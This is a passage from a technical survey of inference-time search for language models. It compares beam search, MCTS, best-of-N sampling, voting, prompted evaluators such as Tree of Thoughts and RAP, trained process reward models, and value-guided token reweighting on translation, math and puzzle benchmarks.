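| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial texts | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Suppose, for example, that a good translation has 20 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of $0.7^{20}\approx0.0008$. If the model gives the end-of-text token a probability of 0.001 at the start, the empty translation is more probable. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and for those of more than 40 tokens, the exact search nearly always returned the empty translation.

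The problem is mainly how the model ranks texts of different lengths. On a subset of the sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations of the same length as those from beam search, and both methods scored 37.0. Dividing the log-probability by the length, a common correction, eliminated the very short translations, but exact search then scored 36.4, slightly below plain beam search.

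Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, worked out which objective beam search does optimize. They start from a token's surprisal, $u_t=-\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, which is high when the token is improbable. For greedy decoding, the objective is

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\lambda\sum_t\Big(u_t(y_t)-\min_{y'}u_t(y')\Big)^2$$

with a very large $\lambda$. The second term is a charge for choosing a token that is much less probable than the best one available at that point. A similar formula for sets of texts gives beam search. In the example, ending the text immediately has a surprisal of 6.9, while the most probable token has 0.36. Even at $\lambda=0.1$, the charge lowers the empty translation's score from −6.9 to −11.2, well below the good translation's −7.1.

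A wide beam weakens this protection, because an improbable early token can stay in the beam until highly probable later tokens make up for it. In Meister and colleagues' English–French test, plain beam search scored 36.4 BLEU with 5 partial texts, 32.8 with 100 and 14.7 with 500. Adding penalties for high or uneven surprisal kept the score at about 36 even with 500. They connect this to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. The penalties only keep the search away from some bad texts and don't measure whether a translation is accurate.

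### Beam search and MCTS in translation

A value function can supply that information if it can predict the score that matters. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) tested this with several kinds of search. Its value-guided beam search ranks partial translations by a weighted sum of the value and the log-probability per token. Its Monte Carlo tree search follows AlphaZero, with a single network for policy and value. Another method samples complete translations and keeps the best, as judged by either the value network or the actual score.

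Each of these methods could use about 50 network evaluations per token. Plain beam search used only 4, since wider beams made it worse. Value-guided beam search must evaluate every extension it considers, so a beam of $k$ texts with $k$ extensions each requires $k^2$ evaluations per token, and 50 evaluations allow a beam of about 7.

One target was BLEU, which requires a human reference translation. Another was multilingual BERTScore, which compares the translation directly with the source sentence, using BERT, a language model trained on many languages, to match tokens with similar meanings.

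| Method | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Multilingual BERTScore, English–German | Multilingual BERTScore, English–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 25.99 | 38.70 | 83.02 | 84.22 |
| Plain beam search | 27.75 | 39.24 | 83.40 | 84.48 |
| Value-guided beam search | 27.17 | 39.33 | 85.10 | 85.80 |
| MCTS | 27.47 | 39.12 | 84.97 | 86.31 |
| Sampling, ranked by value | 26.03 | 38.67 | 84.49 | 85.68 |
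| Sampling, ranked by actual score | – | – | 85.11 | 86.12 |

The value function was hardly worth the extra computation for BLEU, but every method that used it clearly beat plain beam search on multilingual BERTScore. Leblond and colleagues traced the difference to the information available to the value network. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error in predicting BLEU was 0.112 for unfinished translations and 0.111 for finished ones, so having to predict the rest of the text added almost no error. When they gave it the human reference instead of the source sentence, the error fell to 0.065 for unfinished translations and 0.002 for finished ones. Without the reference, the network has to infer what a good translation would be, which is the original problem. A value model for mathematics is somewhat similar, since it has to score a solution without the answer key.

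A high multilingual BERTScore doesn't guarantee a good translation. In English–German, human translations scored 81.4, lower than greedy decoding's output. Leblond and colleagues found that optimizing for the metric encouraged word-for-word translation, which helped at first but made the text less natural when the search was large.

Simple sampling caught up with MCTS as computation increased. In English–French, MCTS led at 10 evaluations per token (85.76, compared with 85.35 for sampling ranked by the actual score) and was still slightly ahead at 100. At 300, sampling led by 86.90 to 86.66, while value-guided beam search had stopped improving at about 85.8. In English–German, MCTS was the worst of the three at 300. Sampling had an advantage in these comparisons because it used the actual score, which is often unavailable. When both methods relied on the value network, at 50 evaluations,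 MCTS did better in both language pairs.

### What MCTS adds to a value-guided beam

TS-LLM includes a value-guided beam search called BFS-V (breadth-first search with a value function). At each step, the policy proposes several next sentences for each partial solution, the value function scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring ones. Probability affects only which sentences the policy proposes. If the program keeps just one partial solution, BFS-V simply takes the highest-valued sentence at each step, which is the method in several of the earlier tables.

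BFS-V and MCTS can use the same policy and value function, but MCTS adds look-ahead and backup. Suppose the value function gives sentence A 0.8 and sentence B 0.7, but continuations of A score about 0.3 and those of B about 0.75. If BFS-V keeps only one partial solution, it picks A and can't undo the choice. After two simulations below A, MCTS has lowered A's average value to 0.47 and switches to B.

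A wider beam can achieve some of this without any backup. If BFS-V keeps both A and B, the continuations of B score higher at the next step and A is dropped. This delays the choice until more text is available. But the beam has to keep B until the mistake becomes visible, which may take many steps, and continuations of A can fill the beam before then.

### Search and sampling at equal computation

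Feng and colleagues compared their searches with two ways of choosing among complete sampled answers. Self-consistency, or majority voting, takes the most common final answer. Their ORM vote adds up the outcome reward model's scores for each distinct answer and takes the highest total. Best-of-N, by contrast, returns the answer with the highest individual score. Suppose six samples give 12 three times with a score of 0.2 each, 15 twice with 0.5 each, and 20 once with 0.9. Majority voting returns 12, the ORM vote returns 15 (total 1.0), and best-of-N returns 20.

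The next table gives the percentage of problems solved, or games won in chess, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Feng and colleagues chose the number of samples so that sampling would use about as many tokens as the tree searches. Each search returns one answer.

| Method | GSM8K | Game24 | PrOntoQA | Chess endgames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, majority vote | 46.8 (500) | 14.6 (684) | 61.1 (273) | 9.8 (782) |
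| Sampling, ORM vote | 52.3 (500) | 50.6 (684) | 83.2 (273) | 73.8 (782) |
| BFS-V | 52.5 (485) | 64.8 (369) | 94.4 (126) | 67.8 (402) |
| MCTS-α | 51.9 (561) | 63.3 (412) | 99.4 (190) | 96.9 (797) |
| MCTS-Rollout | 47.8 (3,400) | 71.3 (670) | 96.9 (210) | 98.8 (615) |

A chess game has no final answer to vote on, so in the chess column the ORM row gives the best result among the sampled games and the majority row gives the average.

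On GSM8K, sampling with an ORM vote tied with BFS-V, and with ten samples (about 1,000 tokens) it did better, reaching 56.4%. Tree search performed best on the other three tasks, although BFS-V didn't beat the best of the sampled chess games. A large part of the improvement over majority voting came from the scorer alone. On Game24, replacing the majority vote with an ORM vote raised accuracy from 14.6% to 50.6% without any search. The policy usually gets these puzzles wrong, so majority voting helps little, while a scorer can pick out a rare correct answer.

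Tree search has a smaller advantage when methods are compared by the running times given earlier instead of by token counts. On PrOntoQA, the ORM vote with ten samples solved 98.0% of the problems in about the same time as MCTS-α, which reduces MCTS-α's lead from 16 percentage points at similar token counts to 1.4 at similar running times. Tree search keeps more of its lead on Game24, where BFS-V took slightly less time than ten samples and solved 12 percentage points more of the problems.

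The limited choice of sentences in the tree explains only part of the GSM8K result. When Feng and colleagues restricted the ten samples to sentences already in the tree, the ORM vote still reached 54.6%, more than any search that returned a single answer from the same tree. A search can also return several answers for a vote, but on GSM8K and Game24 voting improved search less than it improved sampling. Feng and colleagues say this is probably because the tree contains fewer distinct solutions and because the search has already used the value function and ORM, so scoring the answers again adds less.

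### Depth and the cost of an early mistake

A simple model helps explain why the tasks differ. Suppose a solution needs $n$ correct steps, the policy gets each one right with probability 0.6, and a mistake can't be repaired. A sampled solution is then correct with probability $0.6^n$. For four steps, this is 13%, close to the policy's greedy accuracy on Game24, and ten samples include a correct solution 75% of the time. For 50 steps, it is about one in 120 billion, too low for any practical number of samples to help.

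A search that compares six candidates at each step will have at least one correct candidate 99.6% of the time. If the value function always picked a correct candidate when there was one, the search would succeed 98% of the time over four steps and 81% over 50. If it did so only 95% of the time, those success rates would fall to 80% and 6%. Deep tasks therefore need search, but they also need very accurate choices. If look-ahead raised the accuracy of each choice to 99.5%, the success rate over 50 steps would rise from 6% to 63%.

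Chess endgames, which can take up to 50 moves in these tests, fit this description most closely. The policy, GPT-2 small (125 million parameters), won 58.1% of its games with greedy decoding but only 9.8% on average when it sampled its moves. Sampling occasionally picks an improbable move, and one such move can ruin a winning position. BFS-V avoids many of these mistakes, and the two MCTS variants avoid nearly all of them.

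Game24 has only four steps, but a wrong first step often makes a correct solution impossible. A value function can detect the error early, before the search spends compute finishing the solution. GSM8K solutions are also short and can usually be written correctly in several ways. The policy solves 41.4% of the problems on its own, so a few samples often include correct answers, which all give the same number. PrOntoQA's chains of deductions can run to 15 steps, and look-ahead added 5 points to BFS-V's accuracy on that task.

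### Long reasoning chains

Wang, Zhou and colleagues developed Value-Guided Search, a form of beam search, for reasoning models, which write much longer answers than the policies Feng and colleagues used. For a budget of $N$, it keeps $N/2$ partial solutions, generates two alternative 4,096-token continuations of each, and keeps the $N/2$ results with the highest values. This takes roughly as much computation as generating $N$ complete solutions. With larger budgets, it runs several separate beam searches so that the solutions don't all share the same beginning. Finally, it takes a vote over the finished answers, weighted by their values.

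The evaluation used 120 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two high-school competitions, the AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 19.4% with a single answer. With a budget of 256, majority voting reached 39.7%, a vote weighted by the value model 43.2%, and the full search 45.7%. Using the value model to weight finished answers accounted for 3.5 of the 6 points gained over majority voting, and the search added the other 2.5. The 43.2% and 45.7% figures each have an error of 1 point or more.

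Other tests support the view that the search contributes. Accuracy was lower at every budget when the program chose blocks at random but kept the weighted vote. The value model also has to suit the policy's text. With two existing process reward models, search improved on a weighted vote by only 0.4 points, probably because neither model was trained on such long reasoning. Search also brought no similar benefit when the program returned the highest-valued answer instead of taking a vote. Even the full method leaves much room for improvement, since at least one of 256 independent samples was correct on 63.9% of the problems.

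The search also beat majority voting with larger policies, by 5.9 points at 7 billion parameters and 1.4 points at 14 billion. The main results don't include a weighted vote for these sizes, so part of these gains may also come from the weighted vote. At 14 billion, the search did worse than majority voting on the 2025 AIME (59.6% compared with 67.0%), though that test has only 30 problems. The value model was trained on the 1.5-billion model's completions, which may explain why it helped the largest policy least.

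### When a beam beats best-of-N

In an influential earlier study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) suggested that the best method depends on the problem. They tested Google's PaLM 2-S* on 500 problems from MATH. They trained their process reward model on rollouts, so its scores estimated value. They had first trained one on public data with human labels for each step, but even best-of-N easily exploited its errors. They sorted the problems into five levels of difficulty for the language model and chose the search method and settings separately for each level.

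Snell and colleagues chose how to use computation on each problem according to its estimated difficulty. This clearly beat best-of-N at small compute budgets, and at some points it nearly matched best-of-N's accuracy with a quarter of the computation. They argued that harder problems need search or many independent attempts, because the policy may have to try quite different approaches, while an easy problem may only need a revision of the first attempt. On the hardest problems, extra computation of any kind helped very little. The reported savings in computation are also somewhat overstated, because the comparison left out the 2,048 answers sampled to estimate each problem's difficulty.

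Later results qualify these conclusions. In the coverage tests described in the previous section, Yu, Li and Wang also found that search is most useful when there are few samples, but it fell furthest behind sampling on the hardest problems. Wang, Zhou and colleagues found that one group of settings worked well at every budget they tried, so adapting the search to each problem may be less important than it seemed. Two continuations per partial solution worked best for them, whereas earlier researchers had favored four.

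The choice of score still matters at least as much as the choice of search. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) ran the same beam search with two different scores on models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. With perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is per token, widening the beam from one to four made no difference for Qwen and lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. With a process reward model, the same change raised accuracy for all three:

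| Policy | One partial solution | Four partial solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.3% | 51.2% |
| Llama | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Qwen | 71.7% | 75.1% |

Probability is therefore a poor search objective for these models too. But the process reward model was compared with a narrower beam, and voting among four sampled answers might have improved accuracy by a similar amount.

Beam search with a process reward model is still used. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that this method brought a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to about the accuracy of the 32-billion version on three sets of math problems. The result is useful when memory is limited, but it doesn't show that beam search beats sampling with the same small model.

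### MCTS against simpler search with the same value model

In TS-LLM's tests, MCTS-α had no advantage over BFS-V on GSM8K or Game24, but it led by 5 points on PrOntoQA and 29 on chess endgames. The chess gap was partly due to BFS-V using a beam of one. When BFS-V returned several games for the ORM to choose from, it won 93.2% with 854 tokens, close to MCTS-α's 96.9% with 797. Even on chess, the deepest of the four tasks, keeping a few alternatives evidently provides most of the benefit of look-ahead and backup.

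Game24 is harder to interpret because MCTS-Rollout, which can return to earlier steps, did beat BFS-V there, by 71.3% to 64.8%, but used nearly twice as many tokens. BFS-V can roughly match that score by generating several answers (70.9% with 1,600 tokens) or, with fewer tokens, by searching a wider tree. But MCTS-Rollout also improved with the wider tree and stayed about 6 points ahead, so returning to earlier steps seems to have some value of its own.

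The translation results are mixed as well. With the same value network and 50 evaluations per token, MCTS scored half a point higher than value-guided beam search on multilingual BERTScore in English–French and slightly lower in English–German. Both gaps widened as the budget grew. Leblond and colleagues link the quality of MCTS to how easily the value function can be learned, and the English–French training set was about nine times as large as the English–German one.

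MCTS therefore doesn't reliably beat a value-guided beam, and it helps mainly in deep trees where one wrong step can decide the result. A beam is also easier to run in parallel, so it is probably the better first choice for short solutions. For long reasoning chains, Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared several forms of beam search and voting but did not report results for MCTS. Their best block size would leave MCTS little room to look ahead, because an answer has at most four blocks and looking one block further would mean generating another 4,096 tokens.

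## Comparison with prompted tree search

Tree search needs an estimate of how promising each unfinished text is. Prompted tree search gets this estimate by prompting a general language model instead of using a trained value model. The best-known early methods are Tree of Thoughts and Reasoning via Planning, both from May 2023.

### Tree of Thoughts on one puzzle

In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to write the steps of a solution and to rate them. One of their examples is a Game24 puzzle, where the goal is to make 24 from the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each step combines two of the remaining numbers, so three steps leave a single number.

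The program begins by asking GPT-4 to propose several next steps in one reply, which avoids the duplicates that separate samples would produce. Three possible first steps are:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes: (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes: (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |

The program then prompts GPT-4 to judge whether the numbers left after each step can reach 24. GPT-4 tries a few combinations and outputs "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collects three ratings for each candidate, converts them to numbers and keeps the five best candidates. If 4, 4, 10 is kept, the next step might be 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and the last step 4 × 6 = 24. This is a beam search that uses GPT-4's ratings in place of probabilities or a trained value function.

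*Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) includes a version of the rating prompt with three worked examples. One uses the numbers 5, 7 and 8, shows two combinations that make 20 and 21, and rates 24 as "likely". No combination of these numbers makes 24, so even this worked example is too generous. Keeping five candidates partly protects the search from such mistakes.

On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 solved 4% when it wrote out a solution step by step. The search solved 45% when it kept one candidate per step and 74% when it kept five. It generated about 5,500 tokens per puzzle, slightly fewer than 100 step-by-step solutions would take. At least one of 100 such solutions was correct for 49% of the puzzles, which is a fair baseline because a simple program can check a Game24 answer. About 60% of the step-by-step solutions had already failed at the first step.

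Yao and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 in each role. The search solved 64% of the puzzles when GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 evaluated them, 31% with the roles reversed, and 19% with GPT-3.5 in both roles. On this task, a weak proposer lowered the success rate more than a weak evaluator did. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* makes the same point more generally in its subtitle, "Larger Models Excel in Generation, Not Discrimination".

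The evaluator mattered more on small crosswords, where the program abandoned any branch in which GPT-4 rated a remaining clue impossible to fill. The search solved 4 of 20 crosswords with this pruning. When pruning was turned off, it found correct solutions to three others, but it usually failed to return them as its answer. GPT-4 had rejected some correct words because they were rare. For example, it treated "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda".

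### Reasoning via Planning

*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) combined prompted judgements with MCTS. Its method, RAP, uses one language model to propose steps, predict the situation after each step and help score the step. Most of the tests used LLaMA-33B, an early open model from Meta.

On a GSM8K word problem, a step is a smaller question, such as how many apples are left after lunch. The model answers each question several times, and the share of answers that agree serves as a measure of confidence. The program also asks the model whether the question is useful and takes the probability of "Yes" as a second score. The step's reward is a weighted geometric mean of the two:

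$$r=r_{\text{useful}}^{\alpha}\;r_{\text{confident}}^{\,1-\alpha}$$

If the probability of "Yes" is 0.9, half the answers agree and $\alpha=0.5$, the reward is $\sqrt{0.9\times0.5}\approx0.67$. Each simulation continues to the end of a solution, and RAP scores a step by the highest average reward found on any path that follows it. It chooses branches with UCT, an older rule than PUCT, whose exploration bonus depends only on visit counts, not on the policy's probabilities.

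RAP's most striking result was on Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks. It solved 42% of the six-step puzzles, compared with none for ordinary step-by-step prompting of the same model and 40% for GPT-4. But this is weak evidence for prompted judgements, because the reward combined the policy's own probabilities with a count of how many goal conditions the blocks already met, and a simple program can compute that count.

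On GSM8K, RAP reached 48.6% with ten simulations, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote among ten samples. A simulation takes much more computation than a sample because the model has to propose several questions and answer each one repeatedly. Feng and colleagues criticise such comparisons for ignoring the extra computation, and RAP's small lead could easily disappear at equal computation. The results on PrOntoQA's logic problems are better evidence, since RAP relied there on the model's judgement of each step. It answered 94.2% correctly, compared with 89.8% for a majority vote, and 78.8% of its proofs were fully correct, compared with 64.8% for step-by-step prompting.

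### What a prompted judgement measures

Prompted tree search needs no training examples or second network, and it can be applied to any task that someone can describe in a prompt. But the language model must be able to judge its own partial work, which may be as hard as completing it.

A prompted rating also measures something different from a trained value. Tree of Thoughts prompts a language model to judge whether the remaining numbers can make 24, while a trained value function predicts how often a particular policy will make 24 from them. Suppose a small policy solves one position 10% of the time and another 80% of the time. A perfect judge would rate both "sure" because both can be solved, but a good value function would score the second higher. This difference matters most when the policy is much weaker than the judge.

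### The same search with different evaluators

Feng and colleagues compared the two approaches by changing only the evaluator in a search that takes the highest-rated sentence at each step. They ran the comparison with both their fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B and a prompted GPT-3.5 as the policy. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Policy | Evaluator | Game24 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B | Prompted LLaMA2-7B | 9.2 | 37.4 |
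| Fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B | Prompted GPT-3.5 | 21.0 | 45.8 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B | Trained value model | 64.8 | 52.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted GPT-3.5 | 15.5 | 72.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Trained value model | 19.1 | 74.0 |

With the fine-tuned policy, search using the prompted 7B model as the evaluator did worse than greedy decoding on both Game24 (12.7% for greedy decoding) and GSM8K (41.4%). GPT-3.5 was a useful evaluator, but the trained 7B model was far better on Game24 and clearly better on GSM8K.

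The value model had an advantage because it had learned from many scored solutions the same policy wrote for problems of the same kind, while GPT-3.5 had only its prompt. The result shows that training on the task can more than make up for a weaker underlying model, but not how a prompted evaluator compares with a trained one on an unfamiliar task.

The trained value model's lead shrank to 3.6 points on Game24 and 1.3 on GSM8K when GPT-3.5 wrote the solutions. A smaller lead isn't surprising, because GPT-3.5's text was unlike the value model's training data. On Game24, GPT-3.5 may also have proposed too few good steps for any evaluator to help much.

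### How accurate the evaluator has to be

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how good an evaluator must be before tree search is worth using. Their policy, CodeLlama-13B, wrote database queries for the Spider and Bird test sets and Python programs for GSM8K. They compared tree search with repeated correction of a single program and with re-ranking (their name for best-of-N) using five samples.

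To control the evaluator's accuracy, they used the correct answers to simulate an evaluator. It returned the true score with a chosen probability and otherwise returned the reversed score, which was 0 for a perfect program and 1 for a useless one. When that probability was 80% or lower, tree search did worse than both simpler methods. At 90%, it improved sharply and began to beat them.

Tree search probably needs a better evaluator than re-ranking does because it relies on more of the evaluator's judgements. Re-ranking uses the evaluator only to compare finished programs, while tree search also uses it to decide which unfinished ones to extend. As on the deep tasks described earlier, a wrong choice at any step can ruin the result. The 90% figure isn't a general threshold, because real evaluators seldom reverse a score completely and their mistakes tend to recur on similar programs, while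 the simulated mistakes were random.

Chen and colleagues then tested real evaluators on pairs of one correct and one wrong program, and counted how often the correct one scored higher. They asked each evaluator whether a program was correct and used the evaluator's probability of "Yes" as the program's score.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
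| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with the program's output | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

In the last row, the evaluator received the result of running the program, and programs that failed to run scored 0. This helped far more on database queries than on GSM8K. CodeLlama-13B had often preferred queries that couldn't run, a mistake that is easy to rule out.

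Even when the evaluator was GPT-3.5 with access to program output, tree search wasn't clearly better than re-ranking. On Spider, tree search got 66.0% of the queries right and re-ranking got 67.0%. On GSM8K, tree search got 51.0% and re-ranking 47.6%, but tree search ran on only 100 problems and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy above 90% on a fixed set of pairs was evidently not enough, perhaps because a search keeps producing new programs that the evaluator can misjudge. GPT-4 Turbo, the only evaluator above 90% on GSM8K, was never used to guide a search because it cost too much.

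Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. Most of the extra time was spent completing unfinished programs, because language models had been poor at evaluating them directly in early trials. A trained value model avoids this step, so these experiments are stronger evidence against this form of prompted search than against value-guided search in general.

### Newer prompted and trained evaluators

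The models in these studies are long out of date, and the evaluators in Chen and colleagues' tests answered with a single token. But reasoning models can work through a solution before they judge it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level. Experts marked the first error, if any, in each solution, and an evaluator must find that step or report that there is no error. The evaluator's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so one that approves nearly everything scores badly.

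The table compares prompted models with trained process reward models (PRMs). The result for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B comes from *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025).

| Evaluator | Type | GSM8K | Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | Prompted | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Trained | 82.4 | 66.3 | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
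| GPT-4o | Prompted | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on human step labels | Trained | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Trained | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Prompted | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |

Training an evaluator helps a great deal when the underlying model stays the same. It raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 19.9 to 56.5. But OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, beat every trained evaluator in the table, and its lead was largest on the hardest problems. The best trained evaluator, which used about 1.5 million automatically labelled examples, slightly outscored QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model more than four times its size.

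Zheng and colleagues attribute the low scores of models like Math-Shepherd partly to their training labels, which come from rollouts. A step counts as good if the policy often reaches the right answer after it. But 51.8% of the Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer contained an error, compared with 3.5% on GSM8K. For a search that only needs the right final answer, the low F1 scores may matter less than they seem to, because a high value after an error is an accurate prediction if the policy usually recovers.

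In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a model trained without step labels did better on ProcessBench than the same base model when prompted, especially on harder reasoning. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) tested a prompted Gemini-3.1 on synthetic logic problems, where it classified 94.1% of steps correctly and found the first unsupported step in 82.5% of solutions. The paper's own evaluator, trained on such synthetic problems, scored only 19.2 on mathematics.

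Trained evaluators also remain weak across a broader range of subjects. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model trained on step labels for questions from many fields scored 49.5 at finding the first error in new solutions from the same collection.

A strong prompted reasoning model is therefore probably the more accurate evaluator on hard or unfamiliar problems, while a small trained model is more practical inside a large search. In a search over eight steps, with six candidate sentences of 25 tokens at each step, the policy writes 1,200 tokens. A reasoning model that wrote 1,000 tokens to judge each candidate would add 48,000, while a trained value model would add none. However, none of these benchmarks measured how well the evaluators guide a search, so they can't show which would give better answers for the same computation.

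A reasoning model that can judge the steps reliably may also be able to solve the problem by itself. On 100 GSM8K problems, Tree of Thoughts raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 86% to 90%. A strong judge helps more when a smaller model must write the answer, or when solutions are much easier to check than to find.

Developers can also use a prompted model to train an evaluator that takes less compute to run. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a language model to judge whether a step is correct, and to mark it wrong if later reasoning had to repair it, even if the solution reaches the right answer. This addresses the weakness in rollout labels, and most of the prompting happens during training instead of during every search.

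### Tasks with no reward to train on

Training a value function requires a checker, an answer key or a collection of human judgements. Many writing tasks start with none of these. The case for prompting is strongest in such tasks, because the program can still use a language model to choose the best of several drafts.

Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 four random sentences and asked for a coherent passage of four paragraphs, each ending with one of the sentences. GPT-4 wrote five plans and voted five times for the most promising one. It then wrote five passages from the winning plan and voted again. Comparing options is easier than scoring each one alone when quality is hard to express as a number.

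GPT-4 rated the passages produced by tree search 7.56 out of 10 for coherence, compared with 6.93 for passages written from a single plan. Since GPT-4 had also guided the search, its scores could reflect its own preferences. Some of the authors therefore compared 100 pairs without knowing which method had produced each passage. They preferred the tree search passage in 41 pairs and the single-plan passage in 21, and found the remaining 38 pairs about equally coherent.

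The search used about four times as many tokens, and a simpler method scored just as well when GPT-4 was the judge. In that method, GPT-4 wrote a passage without a plan and revised it up to five times, which raised the score from 6.19 to 7.67. The human comparison supports prompted judgement as a way to improve writing, but it didn't include these revised passages, so it doesn't show that the tree was necessary.

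## Steering text toward human preferences while decoding

Human preference data can supply a reward for tasks without an answer key, such as open-ended conversation. A value function trained on that reward can steer the text during generation. Some methods use the value function to adjust the probability of each next token, while others add a tree search to compensate for errors in the value function.

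### The best probability for each token

RLHF maximizes the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so one can solve the problem one token at a time, working backward from the last token. *PITA* (2025), a method for preference-guided decoding, includes a proof that uses this approach.

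Suppose the soft value after adding a token, $Q(s,a)$, is already known for each token $a$ that could follow the text $s$. The next-token probabilities $p(a)$ should then maximize

$$\sum_a p(a)\,Q(s,a)-\beta\sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

The solution is the starting model's probability times an exponential factor, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

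$$p^{*}(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \pi_{\text{ref}}(b\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,b)/\beta}$$

To see why, solve the second equation for $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and substitute it into the first. The objective becomes

$$\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^{*})$$

The first term doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when $p=p^{*}$. The maximum is therefore $\beta\log Z$, which is the soft value of $s$ and serves as $Q$ for the preceding token.

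The three tokens from the earlier search example show the effect at $\beta=0.2$, if their values are taken as soft values:

| Token | Starting probability | Value | $e^{Q/\beta}$ | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.72 | 1.63 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 20.09 | 6.03 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.65 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The average value rises from 0.310 to 0.506. Subtracting the penalty of 0.095 leaves 0.411, which matches $0.2\log 7.82$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the result closer to the starting model. At $\beta=1$, the probabilities are 0.53, 0.39 and 0.08. At $\beta=0.05$, B's probability is 99.9%.

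Rohatgi and colleagues allow any non-negative weight for a finished text, not only the exponential of the reward. For instance, giving a weight of 1 to texts that satisfy a fixed requirement and 0 to all others turns the same procedure into constrained generation.

### Reweighting tokens without a tree

Two groups independently built methods on this rule. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes one from Google, and *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes another, VAS, from MIT. Both methods leave the language model's weights unchanged and train a separate value function on its samples.

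Both also replace the soft value with the ordinary value, which is the average reward when the starting model writes the rest. The ordinary value is easier to learn because the policy stays fixed, but it ignores that later tokens will be steered too. Mudgal and colleagues prove that their rule is optimal for an objective that covers only the next token, and acknowledge that this objective is more restrictive than RLHF's. Han and colleagues present the rule as the solution for the whole text, but it is exact only with the soft value.

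The difference can be large. In the earlier example, one opening always leads to a reward of 0.6, and the other leads to 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. If the starting model gives them equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.1, the rule picks the second opening 27% of the time with ordinary values and 96% of the time with soft values. Soft values favor the second opening because a program that keeps steering can usually reach the ending worth 1. *MAVIS* (2025) addresses this difference by training the value function repeatedly on texts from policies that are already partly steered.

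*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) explains that the value of adding a token, $Q$, equals the value of the resulting text, because appending a chosen token involves no chance. An ordinary value model can therefore supply $Q$, but it has to score each resulting text separately. To reduce computation, VAS scores only the most probable tokens, usually 20, and gives all the others the average of those scores. Mudgal and colleagues instead use a network that returns values for every possible next token in one pass. Han and colleagues tried to train such a network but had trouble with the large vocabulary.

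#### Controlled Decoding

Mudgal and colleagues used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, as both the policy and the starting point for the value function. They compared two training targets. The Monte Carlo target is the final reward of each sampled text. The CD-Q target is the average of the value function's own predictions over all possible next tokens, weighted by the policy's probabilities, which avoids the noise from sampling a single next token.

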